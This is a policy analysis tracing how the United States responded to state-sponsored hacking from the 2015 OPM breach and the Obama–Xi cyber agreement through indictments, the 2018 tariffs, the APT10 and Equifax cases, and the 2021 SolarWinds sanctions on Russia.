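People who apply for a security clearance have to tell the government much of what a foreign spy would want to know about them. The stolen files recorded drug use, gambling debts and treatment for mental illness, and they named friends and relatives. A foreign intelligence service can search the files for employees with money troubles or secrets to recruit or blackmail. It can also put pressure on relatives who live abroad, or write a spearphishing email that mentions one of the target's friends.

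The stolen records could also expose CIA officers who were not in them. The CIA ran its own background checks, so its officers had no OPM file, but State Department diplomats did. Some CIA officers worked in embassies posing as these diplomats, so China could look for them by checking which names on a list of American diplomats in Beijing were missing from the records. Krebs on Security cites a September 2015 *Washington Post* report that the CIA withdrew a number of officers from the Beijing embassy, mainly for this reason.

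Fingerprints can identify an officer who travels under a false name, and the officer cannot change them. The rest of the data would also stay useful for decades. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said China could use it until the people in the files grew old, and that there was "no fixing it", according to Hodgson and colleagues.

The Congressional Research Service reported that none of the data had appeared on criminal markets. Sellers there had claimed to have it, but their files came from other thefts. This suggested that a government was responsible, since an ordinary thief would have tried to make money from millions of Social Security numbers. An intelligence source told Krebs on Security that intruders with so much access might have granted clearances to their own agents, but the Congressional Research Service knew of no evidence that anyone had altered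 the records.

### The decision not to name China

On 25 June 2015 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect" in the OPM theft. He added that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did", and that American agencies would not have hesitated given the same chance. Senior Chinese officials were in Washington that week for annual talks. Vice President Joe Biden and Treasury Secretary Jack Lew publicly complained about theft from companies, apparently without mentioning OPM. In *OPM and Where The Lines Are*, the lawyers Kohne and Turetsky (2015) interpreted this as a wish to keep commercial espionage separate from ordinary espionage.

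By late July the administration had decided not to accuse China publicly, according to SBS's *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*, a reprint of a *Washington Post* report. One official said the benefit of publicly blaming China did not outweigh the possible loss of intelligence. Investigators had probably confirmed China's role partly by intercepting foreign officials' communications, and a public case could have shown Beijing which channels to close. Senior American officials privately told their Chinese counterparts that they held China responsible, and Hodgson and colleagues write that China denied responsibility.

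Ten days later Sanger (2015), in *U.S. Decides to Retaliate Against China's Hacking*, reported that the administration had concluded it must retaliate after all. Sanger's sources were mostly anonymous officials, and they had agreed on retaliation only in principle, although the Washington Times (2015) called this an announcement. They argued that the theft was too large to handle under the usual practices on espionage. "Does the size of the operation change the nature of it?" a senior intelligence official asked, and answered that it clearly did. This would have been a considerable change, because under the existing American rule only the purpose of a theft mattered.

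The mildest options were a diplomatic protest and the expulsion of known Chinese agents, both largely symbolic. Obama's aides also considered economic sanctions modelled on the recent ones against North Korea. But China, unlike North Korea, could retaliate, and the Commerce and Treasury departments listed many ways it could hurt American companies. Another official suggested to the *Post* that Washington could impose sanctions without publicly linking them to the OPM breach, then tell Beijing privately that the breach was part of the reason.

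White House spokesman Josh Earnest said in June that the April sanctions order was "on the table", according to Nextgov's *Does NSA Spying Leave the US Without Moral High Ground*. But the order's clause on theft did not cover ordinary spying.

The Justice Department explored charges like those of 2014. A security official explained to the *Post* why they were unlikely: "Are they going to start to indict NSA guys?" Intelligence officials also feared that a prosecution would expose American operations inside China. Sanger reported that American agencies had placed thousands of implants, or hidden software, in Chinese networks to warn of attacks.

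One covert proposal was to steal or publish information as valuable to Beijing as the clearance files were to Washington. Another was to breach the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, to show Chinese leaders that they could lose control of political debate. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that this would not work, and his colleague Davidson collected outraged reactions from the Chinese press. Segal and another analyst, James Lewis, had told Nextgov in June that American hackers would probably look for the stolen files on Chinese servers and try to delete them. In July, according to SBS, the administration appeared not to have done so. It could have tried later in secret.

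The government responded publicly by improving its own security and paying to protect the victims against identity theft. After a 30-day "cybersecurity sprint", more than half of the largest agencies required strong authentication for almost all users with special access. The House Oversight Committee put the first identity-protection contract, for the 4.2 million employees, at $20 million, and Congress later extended the protection to ten years.

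### The argument over restraint

In June 2015, Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former senior Justice Department official, called even the talk of financial sanctions a "mild, dithering response" to a colossal intelligence disaster (*Why The Weak And Hesitant Response to the OPM Breach?*). He expected nothing stronger, for three reasons. The United States was almost certainly trying to collect the same kind of information about Chinese officials, so it could hardly be outraged. When it catches foreign spies, it usually retaliates against them rather than their country. Harsh sanctions would also harm the United States more than they helped it. Goldsmith therefore predicted nominal sanctions designed for an American audience, but the administration did not impose any.

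Hayden accepted the first of these points. He told the *Post* that he did not blame the Chinese at all, and that as head of the NSA he would have taken such files "in a heartbeat". A month after saluting the Chinese, Clapper warned that intrusions would get worse until the United States created "both the substance and psychology of deterrence". His two remarks are compatible, because an official can think that a rival was entitled to try and still want to penalise it. Admiral Michael Rogers, then head of the NSA, also spoke publicly of the need for "creating costs" for the intruders.

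Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, argued that it was not enough to call the OPM theft traditional espionage, because the traditional response to espionage included penalties. During the Cold War, governments regarded spying as normal, but they also arrested or expelled the spies they caught. A hacker working from China runs no such risk and can steal far more. In his view, the United States was therefore allowing more espionage than before and penalising it less. Expelling Chinese agents would have fitted the Cold War tradition well.

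The Council on Foreign Relations' *Retaliating Against China’s Great Firewall* cites Goldsmith's different view that the administration's difficulties showed how hard it is to deter an adversary by striking back, and that resilience and defence might work better. He favoured deterrence by denial, which OPM had just failed to achieve at even the most basic level.

Some of the reasons for restraint apply equally to thefts from companies. The need to reveal evidence and the risk of Chinese retaliation had not stopped the charges of 2014, and by the end of August the administration was preparing sanctions over commercial theft despite the same risk of retaliation. The objections about precedent and hypocrisy are much stronger when the victim is a government, and they probably explain the restraint in this case.

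### The agreement of September 2015

Xi was due in Washington in late September for his first state visit. On 31 August, Fortune (2015) relayed a report that the administration was debating "unprecedented economic sanctions" on Chinese companies and individuals over financially motivated hacking, and might decide within two weeks. The same day, Paletta and Davis (2015), in *White House Readying Sanctions Plan Against Chinese Firms for Cybertheft*, reported that officials expected to target about five companies that had benefited from stolen American secrets. The planned sanctions did not cover the OPM breach, because officials considered it part of traditional intelligence, according to CIO's *U.S. readies sanctions against China for cyber-spying* (2015).

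Obama added to the pressure publicly on 16 September, when he called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. China quickly sent a high-level delegation to Washington to work out a deal. Former officials told Hodgson and colleagues that Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment, and sanctions around the time of a state visit would certainly have embarrassed it.

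Obama and Xi announced the result on 25 September. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) gives the terms in full:

- Neither government will "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer, including trade secrets and other confidential business information, with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage.
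- Each side will respond promptly when the other asks for information or help concerning malicious cyber activity. Within the limits of its own laws, it will cooperate in investigating cybercrime, collecting electronic evidence and stopping malicious activity from its territory.
- Senior officials will meet twice a year, starting before the end of 2015, to review how well the two sides handle such requests. A hotline will serve for disputes.
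- The two countries will help to identify and promote norms for how states behave in cyberspace, and will set up a group of senior experts to discuss them.

The first of these is the American definition of commercial espionage, which China accepted. This was a real gain for the United States, because China had previously treated the distinction between commercial and other espionage as a double standard. The United States made the same promise in return, but gave up little by doing so.

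The promise was also narrow. It covered only theft of secrets that a government carried out or knowingly supported. According to Obama at the press conference, Xi said he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama accepted this. The theft had to be intended to help companies compete, so stealing weapons designs for China's armed forces would not break the promise.

The agreement did not provide for inspections or set a penalty for breaking it. "Are words followed by actions?" Obama asked, according to the White House's *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). He kept the threat of sanctions, according to Spetalnick and Martina's *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* (2015). But he described sanctions as aimed at individuals and organisations, "not directed at governments". He also said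 that he and Xi had not discussed specific cases.

The agreement did not restrict spying on governments, so Chinese intelligence could have copied the OPM files again without breaking it. Washington had its own reason to leave out such a ban, which would also have covered the NSA. The outcome list affirms the importance of the AP1000 reactors then under construction in China. In one of the earlier thefts, a PLA officer had copied piping specifications for that Westinghouse design in 2010.

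### How much the OPM breach had to do with it

Hodgson and colleagues treat the agreement as a response to the OPM breach and as the only success among their five cases. They argue that the White House pressed China so hard and threatened sanctions mainly because of the scale of the theft, whereas it had applied no high-level pressure over Titan Rain. They think China gave way because Xi was especially sensitive about his country's image before the visit. Their interviewees thought these circumstances were unlikely to recur.

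This is hard to reconcile with the August 2015 reports that the planned sanctions excluded OPM. One possible explanation is an approach that an official had described to the *Post* in July, in which the government would impose sanctions for another reason and mention OPM in private. Hodgson and colleagues' interviewees recall that officials threatened sanctions over widespread espionage, of which industrial espionage was only a part. The breach may well have made the administration more willing to threaten sanctions, even though it publicly cited commercial theft as the reason. However, the interviewees were recalling events from six years earlier, and the officials who spoke in August 2015 had an interest in keeping industrial espionage separate from other espionage. The public evidence does not show how much the OPM breach contributed to the threat.

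The United States had rare leverage over China, and the main promise it obtained was to leave companies alone. Federal agencies gained at most some help with investigations. The improvement that Hodgson and colleagues cite was also in economic espionage, which fell in the following months, though how long the fall lasted is disputed. The case is decent evidence that a threat of sanctions could influence China when Xi badly wanted a successful visit. It does little to show that the United States had found a way to deter theft from its own agencies, because China faced no public penalty for taking the OPM files and its intelligence officers had little reason to expect one for another such theft.

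### The arrests, the malware seller and the lawsuits

In December 2015, after the first of the new meetings on cybercrime, China's state news agency reported that the OPM breach had turned out to be a criminal case, not a state-sponsored attack. *The Washington Post* reported that, shortly before Xi's visit, China had arrested hackers it blamed for the breach. American officials could not confirm that these were the right people. The Chinese explanation is also puzzling, because criminals who had stolen the data for money would presumably have tried to sell it. But it suited both governments, because Beijing could show that it was cooperating and Washington did not have to accuse the Chinese state.

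The United States later prosecuted a man with a possible connection to the breach. In August 2017 the FBI arrested Yu Pingan, a Chinese malware broker, when he arrived in Los Angeles. Prosecutors accused him of conspiring to supply hackers with malware that included Sakula, a rare program that security researchers had linked to the OPM breach. News reports therefore connected him with the stolen personnel records, but the charges concerned intrusions into American companies, not the OPM theft. He pleaded guilty, and the judge sentenced him to time served.

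Federal employees sued OPM and KeyPoint over the poor security that had let the hackers in. The case ended in 2022 with a settlement of $63 million, most of it from the US government.

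## 2016 to 2020: did the penalties for corporate theft change anything?

Nine months after Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not steal business secrets for their countries' companies, the American security firm FireEye reported that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen by 90% in two years. Security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). FireEye gave the agreement much less credit for the decline.

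### The fall in intrusions

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that the firm suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It identified 262 compromises by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, meaning cases in which hackers entered a victim's network from outside. Of these, 182 affected American organisations and 80 affected organisations in 25 other countries. FireEye's count of compromises active each month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

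FireEye's monthly figures count break-ins, but the agreement ruled out only theft meant to help companies compete. The figures combine companies with government bodies, and they depend on what FireEye could see through its own customers and investigations. The firm often could not tell what the hackers wanted. One group packaged files on navigation projects at an American software company in 2014, then came back in early 2016 to look at files on the same project. Navigation technology is useful to both commercial manufacturers and missile designers. Laura Galante, FireEye's director of threat intelligence, acknowledged in Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that motive was hard to judge, but said the firm was no longer seeing data theft on the earlier scale.

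The intrusions continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, including semiconductor manufacturers and an American aerospace company. In several cases FireEye saw the hackers install backdoors or collect passwords but did not see them take data.

The decline also began too early for the agreement to have started it. FireEye dates it to mid-2014, more than a year before Xi's visit. The numbers dipped further just before the visit, perhaps because Beijing held back to avoid bad publicity. Even people at FireEye seem to have recognised the trend late. *The U.S. Hoped Indicting 5 Chinese Hackers Would Deter Beijing’s Cyberwarriors* (Groll, 2015) quotes Jen Weedon, a manager at the firm, as seeing "tactical change but strategic continuity" in September 2015, over a year after the decline began by FireEye's later count.

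### What caused it

The charges against the five army officers fit the timing best, since the Justice Department announced them in May 2014. In June Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman whom American prosecutors accused of guiding military hackers to files on the C-17 cargo plane and the F-35 fighter. He eventually pleaded guilty. Hinck and Maurer's *Persistent Enforcement* (2020), a study of American criminal charges against state-linked hackers, cites later reporting that Chinese officials took Su's arrest even more seriously than the charges against the officers. That is plausible, because Su was in custody and could tell investigators what he knew. Weedon told Groll that the officers' unit had changed how it worked after the charges but was still active.

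The threat of sanctions came in August and September 2015, so it cannot explain why the decline began, but it may explain the dip before Xi's visit.

Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese state is the main alternative to the charges as an explanation for the decline. After taking power in late 2012, he began a campaign against officials and officers who used state resources for their own ends, which would have included army hackers who stole for companies outside their official duties. In February 2014 he took charge of a new central body for internet security, and on the last day of 2015 he moved the military's hackers into a new Strategic Support Force. The anti-corruption campaign began early enough to have started the decline. The new force came too late for that, though the upheaval may have kept the numbers low.

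Part of the fall may be only apparent. Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, think it more likely that Chinese hackers had learned to hide their tracks, or their links to the state, and that Xi's reforms had stopped unauthorised freelancing. FireEye attributed the fall to a mixture of Xi's reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure.

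FireEye describes a single decline across the United States and the 25 other countries. If fear of American penalties had been the main cause, intrusions should have fallen faster in the United States than elsewhere, but the firm published no separate trends to test this. One group stopped breaking into American organisations after 2014 but carried on in Taiwan, India and Japan, as a group afraid of American prosecutors might. Another attacked chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016 without changing its tools. The charges probably contributed to the fall, but the evidence does not show how much.

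### The return

In late 2017 and early 2018, American researchers began to report that Chinese hacking for trade secrets was increasing again. Hinck and Maurer write that some of them thought the work had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service. Bund (2020), in *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, concludes that the 2014 charges achieved at best a temporary lull in the army's operations. If the army handed the work to the MSS, the charges did more to change which Chinese agency stole trade secrets than to reduce the theft.

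The United States was slow to accuse China of breaking its promise. In October 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions and the acting homeland security secretary, Elaine Duke, renewed the agreement with their Chinese counterparts. The next month prosecutors unsealed charges against three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, for stealing from Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the technology company Trimble. Security researchers had linked Boyusec to China's Ministry of State Security, but prosecutors did not allege in the indictment that the state was involved.

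Hinck and Maurer say the delay arose partly because, until December 2018, the charges against Chinese defendants concerned either hacking that had ended before September 2015 or spying without hacking. But their own table dates the Boyusec thefts to as late as May 2017. A better explanation is that the Boyusec charges did not allege state involvement, and the agreement covered only theft that a government carried out or knowingly supported.

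In March 2018 the US Trade Representative, the president's trade negotiator, reported that intrusions into American commercial networks were continuing and that they matched the goals of Chinese industrial policy. That December, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen formally accused China of violating the agreement, citing a new indictment of hackers linked to the MSS. Goldsmith and Williams note that officials were by then describing all-out commercial theft, but allow that better detection may account for some of the increase. Nobody seems to have published a later count comparable to FireEye's, so it is unclear whether the theft returned to its 2013 level.

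### Do charges deter?

Hinck and Maurer counted 24 criminal cases against 93 foreigners for hacking or online influence operations with a stated or suspected link to a foreign government. Seven cases were against Chinese defendants, seven against Iranians, six against Russians, three against Syrians and one against a North Korean. Sixteen of the 24 came under the Trump administration. Eight concerned intellectual property theft, the most common offence, and two concerned attacks on critical infrastructure. American or allied police had arrested 6% of the people charged, and no case named a high-ranking official.

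Goldsmith and Williams call the strategy "a magnificent failure", judged by its public aims and the public record. The hackers lose the chance to travel and perhaps suffer some embarrassment, while China gains billions of dollars' worth of technology and a store of data on American citizens. Because the thefts continued after 2015, Goldsmith and Williams infer that no international norm against commercial hacking exists. They also think that publishing evidence must compromise the surveillance that produced it to some degree.

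Goldsmith and Williams go further and argue that charges can make deterrence worse. An indictment makes public that a foreign state has stolen from the country, and if nothing else follows, other states learn that the United States cannot protect itself or will not retaliate. Secret retaliation doesn't correct that impression, because other states cannot see it. But Goldsmith and Williams do not identify a state that attacked because it had seen an earlier indictment lead nowhere. Hinck and Maurer point to the opposite danger, that once charges have become routine, a theft that draws none may look permitted. Both effects are plausible but very hard to measure, because they depend on what foreign officials privately infer.

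John Carlin, who had overseen the 2014 charges, replied that criminal action alone could not solve the problem and "was never the strategy", according to FCW's *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle* (2019). He wanted the administration to sanction foreign companies that benefited from stolen secrets. His successor, John Demers, said that a norm did exist. He argued that 90% of the economic espionage cases the department had charged in eight years involved China, so the rest of the world was not committing economic espionage. This argument is weak because prosecutors choose which cases to pursue, and they had made China a priority.

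There is better evidence that charges disrupt the groups they name. Bund cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that three Chinese groups stopped operating, at least in their original form, after indictments described their methods: APT1 (Unit 61398), APT3 (the Boyusec case) and APT10 (the December 2018 charges). Boyusec disbanded a month after prosecutors unsealed its case. Groups from Iran, Russia and North Korea reacted less. Rebuilding a hacking operation takes time and money, so the disruption counts as a penalty, but the same hackers may reappear under another name. Prosecutors wrote in the APT10 indictment that the group dropped its internet domains after a public warning in 2007 and replaced its malware and domains after another in 2017, but kept stealing both times.

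Hinck and Maurer (2019), in *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?*, largely agree with the critics about deterrence, finding that the consequences of charges were too small to make states stop. They defend charges for other purposes, such as putting evidence before the public, discouraging private hackers from working for a government, and giving allies something to endorse. They compare charges to the policing of organised crime, which continues even though nobody expects it to end all crime. David Hickton, the prosecutor in the 2014 case, had made a similar comparison with the indictments of South American drug lords, though Groll pointed out that drugs still crossed the border.

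In *The US Playbook for Digital Warfare*, Friedman (2026) defends prosecutions and sanctions on the grounds that the burdens they impose add up, but concedes that they do not necessarily stop hostile operations. This claim is more modest than the Justice Department's publicity, which Hinck and Maurer criticise for repeatedly presenting charges as a key means of deterrence. It is also harder to disprove, because almost any penalty imposes some burden.

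### The tariffs of 2018

In 2018 the United States imposed a much larger cost on China than any indictment had threatened, partly in the name of intellectual property. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the government retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. The Trade Representative's March 2018 report was the legal basis for the first tariffs in the trade war, and by that autumn the two countries had imposed tariffs on hundreds of billions of dollars of each other's goods.

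The official investigation condemned four practices, only one of which was hacking into commercial networks. The others were pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology in exchange for access to the Chinese market, unfair rules on technology licences, and state-backed purchases of American companies to acquire their technology. The government did not say how much of the tariff bill was for each practice. Some of it may have been a penalty for hacking, but there is no defensible way to estimate how much.

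Goldsmith and Williams accept that the trade war could count as a very robust sanction, but say that Trump blurred the message by constantly talking about the trade deficit, and that the tariffs were not tied to particular thefts. This matters for deterrence because a state that wants to avoid a penalty has to know what would end it. If China had stopped all commercial hacking in 2018, three of the four complaints would have remained, along with the deficit. Goldsmith and Williams also ask what China could promise about hacking in a trade deal that Xi had not already promised in 2015.

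The trade war may even have protected Chinese companies from a more targeted penalty. According to a newspaper report that Hinck and Maurer cite, the Justice Department wanted to sanction several Chinese firms when prosecutors were preparing the APT10 charges, but Treasury objected that this would escalate the trade war. Goldsmith and Williams cite another report that Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin blocked the sanctions for fear of derailing the trade talks. By the end of 2018, more than three years after Obama authorised cyber sanctions, the United States had used them against Iranians, North Koreans and Russians, but never against China for commercial hacking.

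It did act against one Chinese company that autumn over stolen trade secrets. The Commerce Department cut the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua off from American components in the same week that prosecutors charged it with stealing designs from the American company Micron. The penalty fell on the firm that stood to profit, as Carlin had recommended, but the case did not involve hacking.

### APT10 and the Navy

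The APT10 case shows how officials treated hackers who stole from both companies and the government. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a label security researchers give to skilled hackers who stay in a network for a long time. On 20 December 2018, prosecutors unsealed the indictment in *United States of America v. Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2018). Zhu and Zhang worked for a company in Tianjin and, prosecutors said, acted in association with the local bureau of the MSS.

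From about 2006 the group broke into more than 45 technology companies and government agencies in at least 12 American states. It took hundreds of gigabytes of data on subjects such as satellites, aircraft and oil drilling. The government victims included two NASA centres and the Energy Department's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

From about 2014 the group also attacked managed service providers, which run other organisations' computers remotely. Breaking into one provider could give them access to many clients. The hackers stole an administrator's password at the provider, used it to log in to the clients' machines, and often moved the stolen files through another client's network before sending them out. They reached companies in at least 12 countries, including a global bank, a biotechnology company and a mining company.

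The group also compromised more than 40 computers to steal US Navy data, including the names, Social Security numbers and salaries of more than 100,000 personnel. This theft was similar to the OPM theft but smaller.

Prosecutors described the Navy theft in the indictment but focused the charges mainly on companies. The three counts are conspiracy to break into computers, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and identity theft. The fraud count concerns only information from "victim companies". For the computer conspiracy, prosecutors relied on broad clauses of the hacking statute, which can cover government computers, rather than the clause that specifically protects information held by federal agencies. They did not charge economic espionage.

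The announcement had the same emphasis. The full title of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged With* names intellectual property and business information as the targets. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein spoke of cheating that gave China an unfair economic advantage, and FBI Director Christopher Wray spoke of harm to American businesses, jobs and consumers. None of the four officials quoted in the release mentioned the sailors' records, although the head of the Defense Department's criminal investigators did mention intrusions into the department's systems.

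The case had diplomatic weight, since twelve allied governments issued statements condemning China's behaviour. It also shows that the United States would name a government victim in an indictment when the same group had also hacked companies, but it is poor evidence that the Navy theft alone would have led to charges.

### Personal data stolen from companies

In February 2020 the Justice Department charged four members of the PLA with the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting agency with financial histories on much of the American population. They had routed their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries and wiped log files daily. Bund writes that the charges covered the breach and the theft of proprietary business information, which gave the case a commercial element. But the stolen data was most obviously valuable to an intelligence service. Credit records show who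 is in debt, and together with the OPM files they could help identify officials worth approaching.

The United States again did no more than charge people in China. In Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers*, Robert Williams, Goldsmith's co-author, called the charges a "hopelessly anemic response" to one of the largest thefts of personal data on record. Just Security's *Disrupt, Don’t Indict* argued that the United States should give up such indictments and disrupt the hackers' operations instead.

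Still, the Equifax hackers faced charges and the OPM hackers did not, although both had taken personal data that would help a spy. Prosecutors also brought charges in other cases of apparent espionage against companies. In 2017 they charged two officers of Russia's FSB and two criminals who worked with them over the theft of data from Yahoo, a case Hinck and Maurer classify as espionage. Canada arrested one of the criminals, and an American court sentenced him to 60 months in prison. In May 2019 prosecutors charged a Chinese national over the theft of data on nearly 80 million people from the health insurer Anthem. Researchers had linked that theft to the Chinese state. Even Su Bin's case was about military aircraft, so it was traditional espionage against a company by the official definition.

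In these cases the victim seems to have mattered more than the purpose of the theft. Companies can lobby for a response in a way that a federal agency cannot. According to Hinck and Maurer, the 2016 charges against Iranians who had flooded American banks' websites with traffic were largely a response to the banks' demands. When officials charge a foreign officer with stealing from a credit agency, they can also more easily call the theft a crime against business and avoid the awkward question about American spies that had held them back in the OPM case.

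Iran was an exception. In February 2019 prosecutors charged Monica Witt, an American, and several Iranians over a conspiracy to hack US intelligence agencies, and the government imposed sanctions the same month. So spying on the government could lead to both criminal charges and sanctions. But Iran had far less economic leverage than China, and the case involved an American accused of helping a foreign government against her own.

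### Russia and the 2016 election

By the time it penalised Russia in late December 2016, the Obama administration had given its own explanation for leaving the OPM theft unpunished. That year Russian intelligence officers had stolen emails from Democratic organisations and published them to influence the presidential election. Obama expelled 35 Russian diplomats and sanctioned Russian intelligence agencies and officers. He had to amend his 2015 sanctions order to cover interference in elections, so the order's narrow wording need not have stopped him from using it in the OPM case, had he wanted to.

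Reporters asked the White House spokesman, Josh Earnest, why the United States had not sanctioned China for the OPM breach. The Washington Examiner's *WH suggests China hack required milder response* quotes him as saying that the breach and Russia's hacking were both malicious but "materially different", because Russia had tried to interfere in a national election. This fits the administration's earlier behaviour, as it had done little about the intrusion into the Democratic National Committee while it thought this was ordinary intelligence collection. Hinck and Maurer likewise suggest that the OPM theft counted as traditional espionage partly because China had not released any of the files.

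On this view, a state could steal a great deal from the US government without a public penalty, as long as it kept the material to itself. The expulsions also show that the Cold War response to spying could still be used against hackers. Earnest would not say whether the United States had done anything to China in private. He added that Chinese leaders had since agreed to follow "norms" in cyberspace, though their 2015 promise did not cover government records.

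## 2020 to 2021: sanctions for SolarWinds, and a statement for Microsoft Exchange

In April 2021 the Biden administration sanctioned Russian companies and expelled ten Russian officials, partly because Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had spied on federal agencies. The SVR had not published what it took, and no evidence has emerged that it passed business secrets to Russian companies. Earlier administrations had usually treated such operations as traditional espionage and imposed no public penalty. Three months later the Biden administration blamed China for the Microsoft Exchange campaign, which broke into far more organisations, but imposed no sanctions.

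### The poisoned update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. In 2020 its customers installed an Orion update in which SVR hackers had hidden a backdoor. Because the customers trusted SolarWinds, the hackers did not have to trick each one separately. Nearly 18,000 customers received the update, according to Kolbe, Borghard and Lieven's *Debate* (2021), an exchange of essays on how the United States should respond.

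The hackers used the backdoor on only a few of these customers, and the Christian Science Monitor's *How Biden is boosting cyber defenses against Russia and China* describes the spying as very targeted. The government estimated that the operation affected nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Biden Administration Announces Expansion of Sanctions Against Russia* (2021). PBS's *U.S. expels Russian diplomats, imposes new round of sanctions* lists the Treasury, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security departments among the agencies. The operation probably began in March 2020, according to the television station KVIA. FireEye, the firm that had tracked the fall in Chinese intrusions, discovered the operation that December, after the hackers had stolen the tools FireEye used to test its customers' defences.

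Officials usually quoted much larger numbers. The White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) says the SVR could have spied on or disrupted more than 16,000 computer systems. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021) says malware was on the machines of "tens of thousands" of SolarWinds customers, more than received the update. These figures describe the hackers' potential access, and the case for a penalty relied heavily on them.

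At first the government classed the operation as ordinary spying. On 5 January 2021, under President Trump, four agencies called it "an intelligence gathering effort" that was probably Russian. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, President Biden's aides reportedly warned him that this label limited his options. In February Anne Neuberger, his deputy national security adviser for cyber, said a compromise this large was more than a single incident of espionage because it could become disruptive. CRN's *U.S. Plans Russian Sanctions For SolarWinds Breach* relayed a *Washington Post* report that the administration was planning sanctions and intended to call the operation "indiscriminate" and "disruptive" to distinguish it from American spying.

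### What each measure answered

The administration announced its response on 15 April 2021, together with penalties for other Russian actions.

| Measure | What it answered | Credit due to SolarWinds |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the SVR and publishing its methods | SolarWinds and other SVR hacking | Most |
| Sanctions on six technology companies | Hacking by three Russian intelligence services | Some |
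| Limits on lending to the Russian state | SolarWinds, election interference and Russian conduct generally | Some |
| Expulsion of ten officials | SolarWinds and election interference | Some |
| Sanctions on 32 people and organisations | Interference in the 2020 election and other disinformation | None |
| Sanctions on eight people and organisations | The occupation of Crimea | None |

The attribution was the measure most closely tied to SolarWinds. The White House named the SVR as the perpetrator with "high confidence", whereas in 2014 it had refused to say who had broken into its own network. The same day, the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, listed five software flaws that the SVR was exploiting. CISA and Cyber Command also published an analysis of 18 malicious files. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Government Responds to SolarWinds Hack, Seeks to Establish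 New Norms* describes this as an effort to weaken Russian hackers by exposing their tools. The disclosures were therefore a small penalty as well as a help to defenders.

*Executive Order 14024* (Biden, 2021) was the legal basis for the new sanctions. It covers "malicious cyber-enabled activities" on behalf of the Russian government and does not require a commercial motive, whereas Obama's 2015 order covered theft only if it was for commercial advantage or private gain. The 2021 order also allows sanctions on anyone who works in Russia's technology sector, even without proof that they helped with a hack.

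Hacking was only one of the order's grounds, which also included election interference, corruption, killings and threats to the security of other countries. Using a single order may have made the overall American complaint clearer, as experts cited in The Nation Thailand's *U.S. imposes economic sanctions on Russia over cyberspying* expected, but it also made it harder for Moscow to tell which conduct had brought which penalty. The order later became the main legal basis for American sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, and the Federal Register records that the president extended the underlying emergency for another year in March 2026.

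Treasury first used the order against six technology companies and research bodies, but not against the SVR itself. According to Treasury, Pasit and SVA did research for the SVR's hacking, while Neobit and AST supported all three Russian intelligence services. ERA Technopolis, a defence ministry technology park, housed hacking units of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Positive Technologies, a security firm, held conventions that the GRU and the domestic service, the FSB, used for recruiting. So only four of the six had worked for the SVR, and Treasury did not allege that any of them had helped with SolarWinds. It also placed Neobit, AST and Positive Technologies under the 2015 order for supporting the GRU or the FSB, which were already under sanctions, so it could have sanctioned those three even if SolarWinds had never happened.

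The limits on lending could have cost Russia the most. Since 2019 American banks had been barred from buying Russian government bonds in foreign currencies directly from the issuer, but over 80% of Russian government debt was in roubles, which the rule did not cover. From 14 June 2021 the ban also covered new rouble bonds. On the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), officials put the rouble bond market at about $185 billion, with foreigners holding roughly a quarter. They expected other investors to become more cautious, which would weaken the rouble and raise Russia's borrowing costs.

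But American banks could still buy the same bonds from other investors, and foreign banks could still buy them directly from Moscow. The law firm Steptoe (2021) expected a limited impact, and Mayer Brown called the change modest. It is impossible to say how much of this penalty was for hacking. The officials on the call linked the day's actions to both SolarWinds and election interference. Chesney (2021) noted in *Sanctioning Russia for SolarWinds* that the debt limits did not seem to rest specifically on Russia's cyber activity.

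The expulsions resembled the Cold War response that Robert Knake had criticised the United States for not using after the OPM theft. The White House said that the ten people expelled included representatives of Russian intelligence services and had acted in a way "inconsistent with their status", the usual diplomatic phrase for spying. Officials again gave both SolarWinds and the election as reasons. Moscow, which denied the hacking, expelled ten American diplomats and banned senior Biden officials from visiting Russia, according to CyberScoop.

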